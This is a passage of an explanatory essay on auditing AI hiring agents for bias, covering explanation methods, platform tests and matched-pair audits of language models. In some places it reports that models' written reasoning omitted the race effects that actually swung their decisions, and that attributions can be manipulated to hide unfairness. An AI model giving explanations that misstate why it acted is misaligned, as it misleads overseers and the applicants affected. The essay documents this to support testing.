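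The second reply concerns systems that nobody can describe accurately in terms of beliefs. An image classifier may recognize dogs by an arithmetic combination of pixel values that doesn't match any human idea, such as having four legs. An explanation in ordinary words would then only approximate what the classifier does, and nobody could tell how good the approximation was. Language models could have the same problem even though they write their own explanations in ordinary words, because those words could describe the computation poorly. The critics would rely instead on explanations of the system's design, but these would help the accountant little, because even a complete description of a neural network's architecture would not tell her why she lost.

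Hill accepts the first premise but disputes the second. He argues that people tolerate opacity in other people because they know roughly what is hidden. Human decision-making evolved slowly and works much the same way in everyone, while AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. A biased manager will probably be biased in familiar ways, but an AI system might discriminate in ways nobody thinks to look for. Hill concludes that the right test is how "stable, uniform, and safe" the hidden process is. He also warns that an AI system's plausible explanations could help conceal a dangerous process.

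Hill is right that our tolerance for opaque human judgment depends on our experience with people, and that this experience doesn't automatically transfer to a new kind of evaluator. But he exaggerates how uniform and safe people are, given how much bias varied between the companies that Kline and colleagues tested. He also gives no evidence that AI evaluators discriminate in new ways, which tests could investigate. And an agent that stays the same for years while thousands of people test it could become more predictable than a hiring panel. Hill allows for this when he says the difference might vanish if AI were as slow to change and as familiar as people. His argument therefore supports testing every new version of an agent more than a permanent rule against machines.

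The double-standard argument overlooks one advantage people have, which is that giving a reason can change what they do next. In follow-ups to the choice blindness experiments of Johansson and colleagues, participants who had defended a face they had not chosen tended to pick that face when they chose again. In another experiment, people who were misled about their own answers to a political question were still influenced by the false answer a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it. A manager who says that forecasting decided the accountant's case may feel bound to judge the next applicant on forecasting, and colleagues may object if the manager doesn't. An agent that starts afresh with each file isn't influenced by its earlier reasons unless the company adds them to its instructions. Human reasons are therefore somewhat more useful for predicting later decisions, but this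 can't help the accountant, who was rejected before the manager gave a reason.

### What changes when many employers use one model

An eccentric manager affects one company's applicants, while a bias in a popular model affects applicants wherever employers use it. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people, such as supreme court judges, also affect a great many others, and that large effects call for more scrutiny whoever causes them. That is a fair answer to the point about size, but if every company uses the same model, an applicant also loses the chance of a different judgment at the next one.

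*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) calls an applicant systemically excluded if no employer offers an interview. Suppose ten employers each interview a quarter of the applicants. If their preferences were random and unrelated, an applicant would have about a 6 percent chance (0.75^10) of being excluded by all ten. If all ten were hiring for the same job and used one model that always ranked applicants in the same order, they would interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75 percent. Using different models from one developer, or only the newest models, raised exclusion a little compared with a random mix, but these increases were fairly small compared with the effect of every employer using the same model.

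Real hiring records show some of this pattern. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) followed applicants across employers that used 42 screening models from one vendor, pymetrics. When two companies used the same model, rejection by one meant rejection by the other. Even when different models assessed them, some applicants were rejected everywhere, and this happened more often than it would have if the decisions had been independent. Human evaluators wouldn't be fully independent either, because they tend to agree about weak candidates. To know how much worse the models are, researchers would need similar records of the same people applying to many human panels.

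Measuring exclusion from interviews also overstates the effect on employment, because ten companies with the same ranking can't all hire the same favorite, so most will have to move down the list. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) therefore looks at who eventually gets a job, and points out that excluded applicants have a strong complaint only if some affordable alternative would reduce exclusion rather than move it to other people. It describes Kyle Behm, who was rejected repeatedly and learned that every company he had applied to used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Using different evaluators might not have created more jobs, but it would have given Behm a chance with one that did not share the fault.

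Scale also has an advantage. Correcting a shared model would help applicants everywhere at once, and a thorough test costs little per employer when thousands can use the result. Both the danger and the advantage are reasons to test widely used models more thoroughly, whether or not the models write out their reasoning.

### What to require before a machine takes over

The insurance company should ask more of an agent than of its managers wherever software makes that possible at a modest cost, which mainly means better records and the ability to rerun decisions. Before the agent replaces the managers, someone should show that:

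1. Race, sex and proxies such as college shift the agent's decisions no more than they shift the decisions of the best human process the company could realistically run.
2. Among applicants who would do the job equally well, the agent's choices don't favor one group more than the human process does.
3. No other version of the agent chooses equally good employees while relying less on proxies.
4. The company and outside investigators can rerun any past decision on the same model, with the same instructions and the same information.
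5. A rejected applicant can get a second opinion from an evaluator that doesn't use the same model.

Testing the first requirement takes enough matched pairs to support a conclusion. If changing the college shifts the managers' decisions by 4 percentage points and the agent's by 1, but either figure could be off by 5 points, the company hasn't shown that the agent is better. If the managers' figure remains too uncertain, the company should set a fixed limit for the agent, such as 1 point, instead of assuming that the managers are worse.

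For the second, the company can use the method that Jung and colleagues applied to police stops, which works the same way for human and machine decisions. An analyst estimates how productive each applicant would be, then compares how often people with similar estimates get the job. But the company only sees the performance of people it hired, so estimates for everyone else are partly guesswork. The analyst should also report how wrong those estimates would have to be to change the result.

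The third follows a test that Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes for the law. He imagines a bank whose model predicts default from changes of last name and the number of joint accounts, which help only because they reveal divorce. If another model predicts default equally well without such proxies, the bank should use it. For cases where the alternative is somewhat less accurate, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop limits on how much a tool may rely on proxies. The insurance company can apply the basic test by hiding college names from the agent. If the agent picks equally good analysts without them, the names should stay hidden.

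These results apply only to the version of the agent the company tested, so the company needs to test again if it changes the model or its instructions. It should also record every case in which a manager overrules the agent. Otherwise, the managers' biases can return without anyone noticing.

Explaining itself well doesn't help the agent meet any of the five requirements. Its reasons may be useful, but the company should treat them as it treats the managers' reasons, as claims that need checking. If a vendor won't keep old versions of its model available, or forbids customers to test it, the company would give up the main advantage machines have over people. It would do better to keep its managers and give them a structured interview to use.

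## Choose what the system will expose

The tests that the insurance company runs before replacing its managers will show how an agent treats groups of applicants. People who want to check one decision, including the accountant, also need information about that decision. The company can provide it in five main ways, which reveal different things even though people call them all "transparency" or "explainability."

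| What the company exposes | What the accountant might receive |
|---|---|
| A scoring rule people can read | The formula that turned her work history into a score |
| Feature attributions | A list of how much each item in her file raised or lowered the score |
| A counterfactual explanation | "With one more year of forecasting experience, you would have advanced" |
| Stated reasons | A paragraph comparing her experience with the job description |
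| A log | A record of the documents the agent read, the tools it called and the scores it gave |

The rule is the decision procedure, so it is always an accurate account of how the system decides. Attributions and counterfactual explanations come from experiments that someone runs on the system afterward. The model writes the stated reasons, and ordinary software around the model records the log.

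### A rule people can read

Suppose the company advances everyone who scores at least 24 points on this rule:

Score = 4 × years of experience (at most 5) + 10 for a degree − 3 × years of career gap

Every applicant has five years of experience and a degree, so everyone starts with 30 points and loses 3 for each year of career gap. Someone with a two-year gap scores 24 and passes, while someone with a three-year gap scores 21 and fails. Forty percent of the women and 10 percent of the men have gaps of three years or more, and everyone else has a gap of two years at most. So 60 percent of the women and 90 percent of the men pass. The impact ratio is 60/90, or 0.67, well below the four-fifths benchmark.

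Anyone who reads the rule can see that it doesn't lower a woman's score for being a woman. But the pass rates can't be learned from the rule alone, because they depend on which applicants have taken time off, and that information is in their files.

Once someone has counted who passes, the cause is easy to find, because the rule has only three items and these applicants differ only on the career gap. The effect of a change is also easy to see. With a penalty of 2 points a year, for example, people with three-year gaps would pass. The rule can't show whether any penalty is justified, since that depends on whether people with long gaps do the job less well.

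### The case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for using rules like this. Rudin argues that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in places, because an explanation that always matched the system could replace it. If an explanation matches the system's decisions 90 percent of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and the people being judged can't tell whether it is wrong about them.

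Rudin rejects as a myth the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning facts already sorted into meaningful columns such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Being able to interpret the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led the team to errors in the data.

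Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks make mistakes in 1 percent of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one. On data from Broward County, Florida, a much simpler model was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of three conditions:

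- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses.
- The person has more than three prior offenses.

This model treats young men and young women differently. A judge or a defendant can see that at once and object to it, which they couldn't do if the same difference were hidden among 130 factors.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) are less optimistic about accuracy. Their survey of more than 300 publications, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes a "trilemma" in which fairness, accuracy and explainability conflict for reasons that better engineering can't fully remove. That may be true in general, but a company can't tell from it how much accuracy it would lose on its own task by using a readable model. Rudin has proposed requiring organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate a readable model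 is on the same task. The insurance company can ask vendors for that comparison without waiting for a law.

Language is a bigger problem for her argument. The career-gap rule uses three facts already extracted from the résumé. No short rule can be used to assess from the résumé itself whether the accountant's forecasting work was harder than another candidate's, or whether the argument in a student's essay holds together. A rule could count keywords, but that would measure something else. Rudin's claim about accuracy is mainly about structured data, so this limits her argument more than it refutes it. A lender that decides on income, debt and payment history should probably use a readable model, but an employer that wants applications read needs either people or a language model.

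### Feature attributions

A feature is one item of information about a case, such as years of experience. Feature attribution methods estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision. The two most common, LIME and SHAP, work on a black box because they only need to run it.

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations." To explain the decision on one file, it does the following:

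1. It makes many altered copies of the file, for instance with a different career gap or with some words removed.
2. It runs the system on every copy.
3. It gives the copies most like the original the most weight.
4. It finds the simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that best reproduces the system's answers on those copies.

LIME explains a model's prediction using the weights in a simple formula that approximates the model near that case. In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) used LIME on a neural network they had trained on COMPAS data. For one person the network labeled high risk, LIME pointed to the number of prior offenses, the length of a jail stay and not being over 45.

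SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from the average outcome for all applicants, reveals one person's features one at a time, and records how much each new fact changes the expected outcome. Because the order matters, SHAP averages over every possible order. For n features, the contribution of feature j is:

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

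The sum runs over every set S of the other features, where |S| is the number of features in S and v(S) is the expected outcome when only those features are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j, and the second is the change in the expected outcome from adding j. The contributions always add up to the difference between this person's outcome and the average.

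The career-gap rule shows how this works and how it can mislead. Suppose half the applicants are women, so that 75 percent of all applicants pass, and one woman fails because of a three-year gap. Her experience and degree contribute nothing because every applicant has the same. If SHAP reveals her sex first, her expected chance of passing falls from 75 percent to 60, and revealing the gap then lowers it to 0. If SHAP reveals the gap first, her chance falls from 75 percent to 0, and revealing her sex changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives −7.5 points for sex and −67.5 for the gap.

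SHAP attributes part of her lower score to sex, though the rule never uses it. This version of SHAP fills in unknown facts from what is typical of people like her, and women have longer career gaps. Another version fills them in as if sex and career gaps were unrelated, and it assigns 0 to sex and −75 to the gap. The second version describes the rule's arithmetic correctly, while the first also reflects a pattern among the applicants. A company that used the second could truthfully report that sex contributed nothing to any decision, even though the impact ratio was 0.67.

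Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica confused these two things when it investigated COMPAS. ProPublica built a simple model that approximated the tool's scores using race, among other factors, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without using race directly. Rudin prefers to call such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, which is a better name. A summary can still help someone who wants to know which groups a system disadvantages.

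Both methods suit language models poorly. Exact SHAP values for 20 features require more than a million combinations, and a résumé has hundreds of words, so the software has to rely on a sample of combinations. Deleting words one at a time also produces text unlike any real application, and the model's output for that text may reveal little about how it evaluates normal applications.

### What surveys find about explanation methods and fairness

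Many researchers expect attributions to reveal discrimination. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) gives the example of a rejected home loan where LIME or SHAP shows that the applicant's gender contributed most to the decision. This can work when the system uses gender directly, but it helps less when the system uses a proxy for gender.

In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) collected claims from 175 articles. They found that the claims were often vague, gave little detail on what fairness meant, or overstated what the methods could do. A low attribution for a protected attribute doesn't guarantee that groups will get equal outcomes, as the career-gap rule shows, but some articles treated it as a guarantee. Equality doesn't require a low attribution either, because a system may have to use a protected attribute to correct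 for unequal data, as in the college admissions simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues. Deck and colleagues add that LIME and SHAP don't account for correlations between features, which is how proxies go unnoticed.

The tools often lack functions an investigator would need. Alikhademi and colleagues rated four on the COMPAS data: LIME, an IBM toolkit, and the built-in measures of two simpler kinds of model. All four could identify influential features, but none had a function for examining sensitive attributes or finding problems in data preparation. Only the IBM toolkit could compare accuracy between groups. The researchers checked only whether each function existed, so the ratings don't show how well the tools would perform with the missing functions added.

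*Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) also concludes that explanations computed afterward should be useful for diagnosing unfairness "but often are not." People who control a system can also manipulate its attributions to hide unfair decisions. Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that no method limited to inputs and outputs can certify a fair process, because two systems can agree on every file the method tries and differ on others. They are right, but any test on a sample of files has the same limit, which is a reason for investigators to choose realistic files without the vendor's help.

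There is little evidence on whether explanations help the people who read them. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI had tested their explanations with people. In one early test, reported in *Explaining Models* (2019), Liao, Zhang and colleagues showed four styles of explanation to more than 160 online workers. They found that the best style may depend on whether the unfairness affects the whole model or only particular cases.

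Attributions may be more useful for comparing groups than for explaining single decisions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes training a second program to guess people's sex or race from the SHAP values of their decisions alone. If the program does better than chance, the system's reasons differ between groups. This can happen even when outcomes are equal, for example if the system favors women on one feature and penalizes them on another. The test would detect the career-gap rule. With equal numbers of men and women, 80 percent of the applicants who fail because of a long gap are women, so the program could guess their sex fairly well. But the test would also flag a professional license that the job requires if more men than women held one, so people need to judge the differences it finds.

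### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the file that would have reversed the decision. Rudin's example is a rejected borrower who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. One standard method searches for an altered file x′ that minimizes:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, x is the original file, f is the system's score and y′ is the score the applicant needed. The first part penalizes altered files that miss that score, the second penalizes large changes, and λ sets the balance between them. Someone has to define d, the measure of how large a change is, by deciding, for example, whether an extra year of experience is a larger change than an extra certificate. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, and that a system can't account for circumstances missing from its data.

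*Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) notes that researchers have proposed many methods for finding counterfactuals but rarely tested them against one another. Without an agreed standard for the best explanation, the company that provides it gains influence over the person who receives it. Suppose the accountant would have advanced with either another year of forecasting experience or a different college on her résumé. The company decides whether to tell her about the experience, which sounds like career advice, or the college, which sounds like evidence for a lawsuit.

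A counterfactual explanation therefore reveals bias only if the search happens to change a protected attribute or a proxy and the company reports the result. Investigators can avoid this problem by using matched pairs, where they choose the change themselves. But changing only the applicant's sex would never flip a decision under the career-gap rule, so they also need the pass rates.

The explanations can also be less useful to one group than to another. An applicant who fails the career-gap rule already has the degree and the maximum credit for experience, so only a shorter gap would help, and nobody can shorten a gap in the past. Four in ten women would receive this useless advice, compared with one in ten men. Popoola and Sheppard list scorecards among the systems that can be designed so that acting on an explanation is equally hard for every group, but this scorecard does not meet that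 standard, even though it is perfectly readable.

### Stated reasons and logs

Stated reasons are the only option on this list that addresses the content of a résumé in ordinary language. They let applicants point out factual mistakes, and they can reveal bias if the agent openly cites a protected attribute or an obvious proxy. If the reasons contain nothing improper, the reader learns little without separate tests of whether they reflect how the agent reached its decision.

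An agent's stated reason is a claim about why it acted, and a log of its actions lets a reader check parts of that claim. If the agent writes "I confirmed that her license is current," the log shows whether it ever contacted the licensing board. The surrounding software has to create the log automatically, because a list of steps the model writes itself is another claim that needs checking.

Logs can reveal unequal treatment before the verdict. The company might find that the agent opens the work samples of applicants from some colleges and skips those of others, or that it runs extra web searches on applicants with foreign names. The log could also show that the agent saw a photograph or a religious affiliation that the company had meant to hide. But it can't show how much any document affected the verdict. The agent may have read the accountant's entire portfolio and given it no weight.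 Most of the processing between reading a document and giving a score happens in the model's activations, which an ordinary log doesn't record.

### Tests of two recruitment platforms

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, shows what employers can see. The London-based campaign group tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, through free trials in early 2026. Both give each applicant a match score and a written summary.

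Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes how two staff members created ten identical job listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, then applied to each with the same résumé. Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the legal officer applications and from 1.9 to 3.3 for the technologist ones. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologist applications the same score of 28 percent. The staff also gave the same scripted answers in each of Talenteria's AI-led video interviews, and the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

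This matters for explanations because the researchers later set a passing score of 6 on Talenteria, which is within the range of scores the legal officer's résumé received. If one copy fails and another passes, the difference is chance. A summary that attributes the failure to a lack of experience can't explain the difference, since both copies list the same experience. A counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change that would get the applicant through, would be just as unreliable if it came from a single run, because the same résumé might pass on another run.

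The summaries didn't explain the scores either. One from Talenteria said that the applicant for legal officer had less than three years of relevant experience, below the seven needed for a higher score, and gave the application 7 out of 10. A recruiter could check the claim about experience against the résumé, but couldn't tell why the score was 7 rather than 5. The wording of the summaries also varied between identical applications.

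Recording scores and outcomes together revealed a different fault. Several technologist applications scored 2.83, so Talenteria should have rejected all of them, but it moved only two to the reject folder. Even good summaries could not have shown this error, because it occurred after the scoring.

In one case, a stated reason helped. A screening question asked which programming languages the applicant knew, and the expected answer was Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript. The researcher's answer included three of those plus Rust and SQL, and received one star out of four. The platform explained that Java and C# were missing and that some languages were not on the list. Privacy International argues that a human recruiter would have been more flexible, since someone who knows C++ and Rust could learn the missing languages. The employer can correct that fault by changing the question, even if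 the explanation left something out.

Both platforms also favored résumés written by ChatGPT. On Talenteria, the ChatGPT version of the technologist's résumé never scored below 4.4 and the human-written version never scored above 3.3, even though the ChatGPT version had placeholder text where the degree should have been. The two versions weren't a matched pair, since they differed in many ways. Talenteria (2026) replied that a résumé tailored to the job description may score higher because it contains more matching terms. That explanation is plausible, but it does little to justify the scores.

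Talenteria also said that it had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 models to GPT-5 models and that recruiters could now override scores. It added that human reviewers, too, weigh the same résumé differently. Manatal did not respond. Talenteria's point about human reviewers is fair, and Privacy International did not run the same test on people. It replies in its report that human recruiters can at least explain their reasoning, but that is too generous, because people confidently explain choices they never made.

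These tests measured consistency and did not vary race, sex or any other protected attribute, so they can't show whether either platform discriminates. They do show that a vendor can give an employer a score and a written explanation but no way to connect the two.

### What to ask the vendor for

The company can expose the system's work in several ways, so that each makes up for a weakness in another. It can have the agent rate each applicant on a few agreed criteria, such as forecasting experience and software skills, instead of giving a single verdict. The agent also quotes the résumé lines that support each rating, and a published formula adds up the ratings. The software logs every rating, every document the agent opened, and the model version. Recording the version matters because Talenteria releases a new version of its product about once a month.

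With this design, the accountant can check the arithmetic and dispute her forecasting rating without rebutting a page of prose. The company can see which criterion produces a gap between groups, as it could with the career-gap rule. It can also run each file several times and average the ratings, so that results near the pass mark depend less on chance.

Popoola and Sheppard discuss a related design, the concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts that people understand and then bases its decision on them. They warn that information about protected attributes can leak through the concepts. The same could happen here if the name of the accountant's college lowered her forecasting rating from 4 to 3. The formula would then include the biased rating in her total, so the company has to test the ratings as well as the final decisions.

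## Test the decisions with matched cases

To test the agent's ratings and decisions, the company can give it matched pairs of files and compare the results.

### How to run the test

Suppose the company wants to know whether naming a historically Black college, like the accountant's, lowers an applicant's chances. It can proceed as follows:

1. Collect 1,000 résumés from past applicants for analyst jobs.
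2. Make two versions of each, one naming a historically Black college and the other a college of similar standing in the same region.
3. Run the agent on all 2,000 files separately, with the instructions and job description it would have in real use.
4. Count the flipped pairs in each direction.

Say the agent makes the same decision on both versions in 895 pairs. In 70 pairs it advances only the version with the other college, and in 35 it advances only the version with the historically Black college. The gap between the pass rates is (70 − 35)/1,000, or 3.5 percentage points. The 895 pairs with matching decisions add nothing to the gap.

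McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain a split of 70 to 35. If the college made no difference, each flip would be like a coin toss, and the 105 flips should divide about evenly. With b and c standing for the two counts:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (70 − 35)² / (70 + 35) = 1,225 / 105 ≈ 11.7

If the college didn't matter, the test would give a value above 3.84 about 5 percent of the time. A split uneven enough to give 11.7 or more would occur about six times in 10,000 (a p-value of about 0.0006). A more cautious version of the test subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 11.0 and a p-value of about 0.0009.

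The four-fifths benchmark would miss this bias. If 50 percent of one version and 46.5 percent of the other pass, the impact ratio is 0.93.

The test can't show which of the 105 flips the college caused and which happened by chance. Chance flips go both ways about equally, so they don't create a gap. The company can estimate how many flips happen by chance by running identical files twice. If 70 of 1,000 identical pairs flip, chance probably explains most of the 105.

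The accountant's own file needs many runs for the same reason. The company could run her résumé 200 times with historically Black colleges and 200 times with other comparable colleges. If she advances in 30 percent of the first set and 50 percent of the second, listing a historically Black college hurt her chances.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used McNemar's test on 14 language models. They created 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for about 6,000 real job postings, with a distinctively Black name on one profile in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. Each model had to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer the applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers within 1,396 pairs, favoring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs. Of the 13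 later models, nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap.

Testing many models, or many attributes of one model, makes it more likely that some gap will look significant by chance. One remedy is to divide the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. When Gao and colleagues did this, two of the nine gaps in favor of Black names were no longer significant. The company should do the same if it tests race, sex, age and college together.

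### Why machines are easier to test

The number of files a test needs depends on the size of the gap it has to detect. Researchers commonly ask for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of that size, at the 5 percent significance level. For those choices, two approximate formulas apply:

Matched pairs needed = 7.85 × f / d²

Applications needed per group = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

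Here d is the gap, f is the share of pairs that flip, and p is the share of applications that succeed. The pairs formula applies when one evaluator reads both versions of a file, and the other formula applies when every application goes to a different person.

Kline and colleagues found a racial gap of 2.1 points among large American employers. To detect a gap of that size, a test of an agent needs 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.021², or about 1,800 pairs, if the decision differs within 10 percent of pairs. A test of people needs 7.85 × 0.375 / 0.021², or about 6,700 applications per group, if each application reaches a different person and 25 percent succeed. Testing the agent therefore takes about 3,600 runs, compared with about 13,400 applications that people have to read.

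The difference arises because recruiters vary in strictness and résumés vary in quality. When the same agent reads both versions of a résumé, most of this variation cancels out. The runs are also cheap. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* that scoring 1,000 applications cost between $0.80 and $21, depending on the model. At those prices, 3,600 runs would cost at most $76, though an agent that searches the web or calls other tools would cost more.

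The pairs formula assumes the pairs are independent. A company with only 180 résumés can't make ten pairs from each and count them as 1,800 independent pairs, because an oddity in one résumé affects all ten of its pairs. Gao and colleagues had four pairs for each job posting, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole postings rather than single pairs.

### Simple tests can miss the bias

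An agent can pass a test on résumés alone and then fail when it also gets the information a real employer would supply. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from information technology workers, with names that signaled race and sex, and tried four instructions not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias when given simple prompts like those in earlier studies.

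The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small, a model whose weights anyone can download, rose from 2 points to 11 under the same instructions against bias. When the company was Meta, three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in their yes-or-no answers. Telling a model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates could also create a gap. The largest gaps were about 12 points. Wherever realistic details produced a bias, it favored Black over white candidates and women over men.

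Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted the statements. Nobody reading the instructions could have predicted which combination of details would produce a bias.

One of their tests closely resembles the accountant's case. They removed the names and added membership in an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are not. The models favored Howard and Morehouse. These colleges differ in more than race, but the gap shrank when the researchers edited activations that tracked race. If the insurance company's agent behaved like these models, the accountant's college would have helped her, and the company would need another explanation for why she lost.

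Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords about race and gender, had another language model review it, and found no mention of either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés, and its reasoning on those résumés never mentioned race or gender. Some of the 63 may have flipped by chance, which would leave nothing to mention, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Counting the decisions revealed a problem that a supervisor could have missed even after reading every explanation.

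The wording of a job advertisement can also affect candidates' scores. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), who work for a recruitment company, tested six small models. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, while words such as "collaborative" partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who weren't white. The researchers told the models each candidate's sex or race, so the effects may be smaller when a model has to infer sex or race from a name.

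Karvonen and Marks's figures may not apply to a particular vacancy, because even their realistic prompts mostly lacked a detailed job description. The company should therefore test the agent with its own job advertisements, company description and pass mark, and retest it when any of these changes.

### What differs between the two versions

A matched-pair test measures the effect of everything that differs between the versions, which can be more than the tester intended. Keita and colleagues prepared 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was 1.0 to 2.8 percent higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

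The male and female versions had the same work history, education and skills, but their wording differed as well as their names and pronouns. In one example, the résumé described the man as "technical" and a "technical lead," and the woman as "understanding" and a "people manager." The researchers chose such wording because people often describe men and women this way. A higher salary for the male version could therefore come from the applicant's apparent sex, the wording, or both.

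Keita and colleagues separated the effect of the name, title and pronouns from the effect of the wording, using 300 of the résumés and four models. They put male names, titles and pronouns on résumés with the female wording, and female ones on résumés with the male wording. When DeepSeek acted as an ordinary recruiter, the male name, title and pronouns raised the salary by about 1.5 percent and the male wording raised it by about 1.0 percent, accounting together for the full 2.5 percent gap. The wording had a significant effect in all eight combinations of model and role, while the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect in only four.

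The insurance company must decide which of these effects to measure. A test that changes only the name shows whether the agent treats the same record differently for a man and a woman. It misses the harm to women whose résumés use warmer language for equally good work. A test that also changes the wording captures that harm, but an employer might reasonably care whether an applicant led technical work.

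Testers also need to check that the agent detects the signal. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the intended group, the models were right at least 98.5 percent of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8 percent of the time for white versions, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. If a test finds no difference between two groups, the signal may have been too weak.

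Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Small Changes, Big Impact* that removing names from résumés doesn't prevent bias. They wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a man or a woman from one of four ethnic groups. Models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages, and could usually tell sex from the activities and hobbies. Across 18 models, versions suggesting Chinese and Caucasian men tended to do best, and Malay and Indian versions tended to do worst.

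Some of these details might be relevant to a job, since a robotics club can suggest technical interests. So Tan and colleagues ran a separate test for jobs that didn't require any particular language, changing only the applicant's languages. The version suggesting a Chinese applicant won most often in all four models they tried.

The average gap between the best and worst groups was modest, at 6 or 7 points. A larger problem appeared when the models scored each résumé from 1 to 100. If the added details made no difference, every version of a résumé would tie for the top score. But when the models gave only a score, the average group had a version among the top scorers for about 30 percent of jobs. A company that interviews only the top scorers can therefore reject candidates over tiny, irrelevant differences in score.

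### Why studies disagree about who benefits

| Study | What differed between versions | What the models returned | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Names | Yes or no to a phone interview | White and male names with the 2023 model; Black and female names, or neither, with later ones |
| Karvonen and Marks | Names or colleges | Yes or no to an interview | Almost nobody in simple prompts; Black and female candidates in realistic ones |
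| Keita and colleagues | Names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and wording | A salary | Men; racial differences depended on the model |
| Tan and colleagues | Languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies | A winner or a score | Mostly Chinese and Caucasian men |

These results can all be true, because the studies put different questions to different models about different groups of people.

The model and its version matter. Among OpenAI's models, Gao and colleagues found a gap of 2.1 points in favor of white names in 2023, 0.6 points in favor of Black names in 2024, and no clear gap in 2026. They suggest that developers first trained their models to avoid the old bias, overcorrected, and then improved. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it, and outsiders can't see enough of the training to check it.

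The type of decision also matters. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek's model was 2.1 points more likely to advance women. In the experiment by Keita and colleagues, a DeepSeek model acting as an ordinary recruiter gave higher salaries to résumés with men's names and pronouns, even when the wording was the same. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but a single agent could well interview women more often and offer them lower salaries.

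Scoring and ranking can also give different results. Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) found in *FAIRE* that GPT-4o-mini's average scores were nearly the same for every racial group. When the same model ranked five résumés at a time, Black applicants ranked better than second on average and Native American applicants ranked worse than fourth. The résumés in each ranking came from different people, so differences in quality may explain part of the gap. Still, a company that uses rankings shouldn't rely on a test of scores.

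As with its managers, the company can't safely guess the direction of an agent's bias and correct for it.

### Tools that pass on average

Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out within a single audit. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for a warehouse job, and another 100 of each apply for a finance job. A tool recommends 80 Black and 60 white applicants for the warehouse job, but 40 Black and 60 white applicants for the finance job. Overall it recommends 120 of 200 in each group, so the impact ratio is 1.0, even though the ratio for the finance job alone is 0.67.

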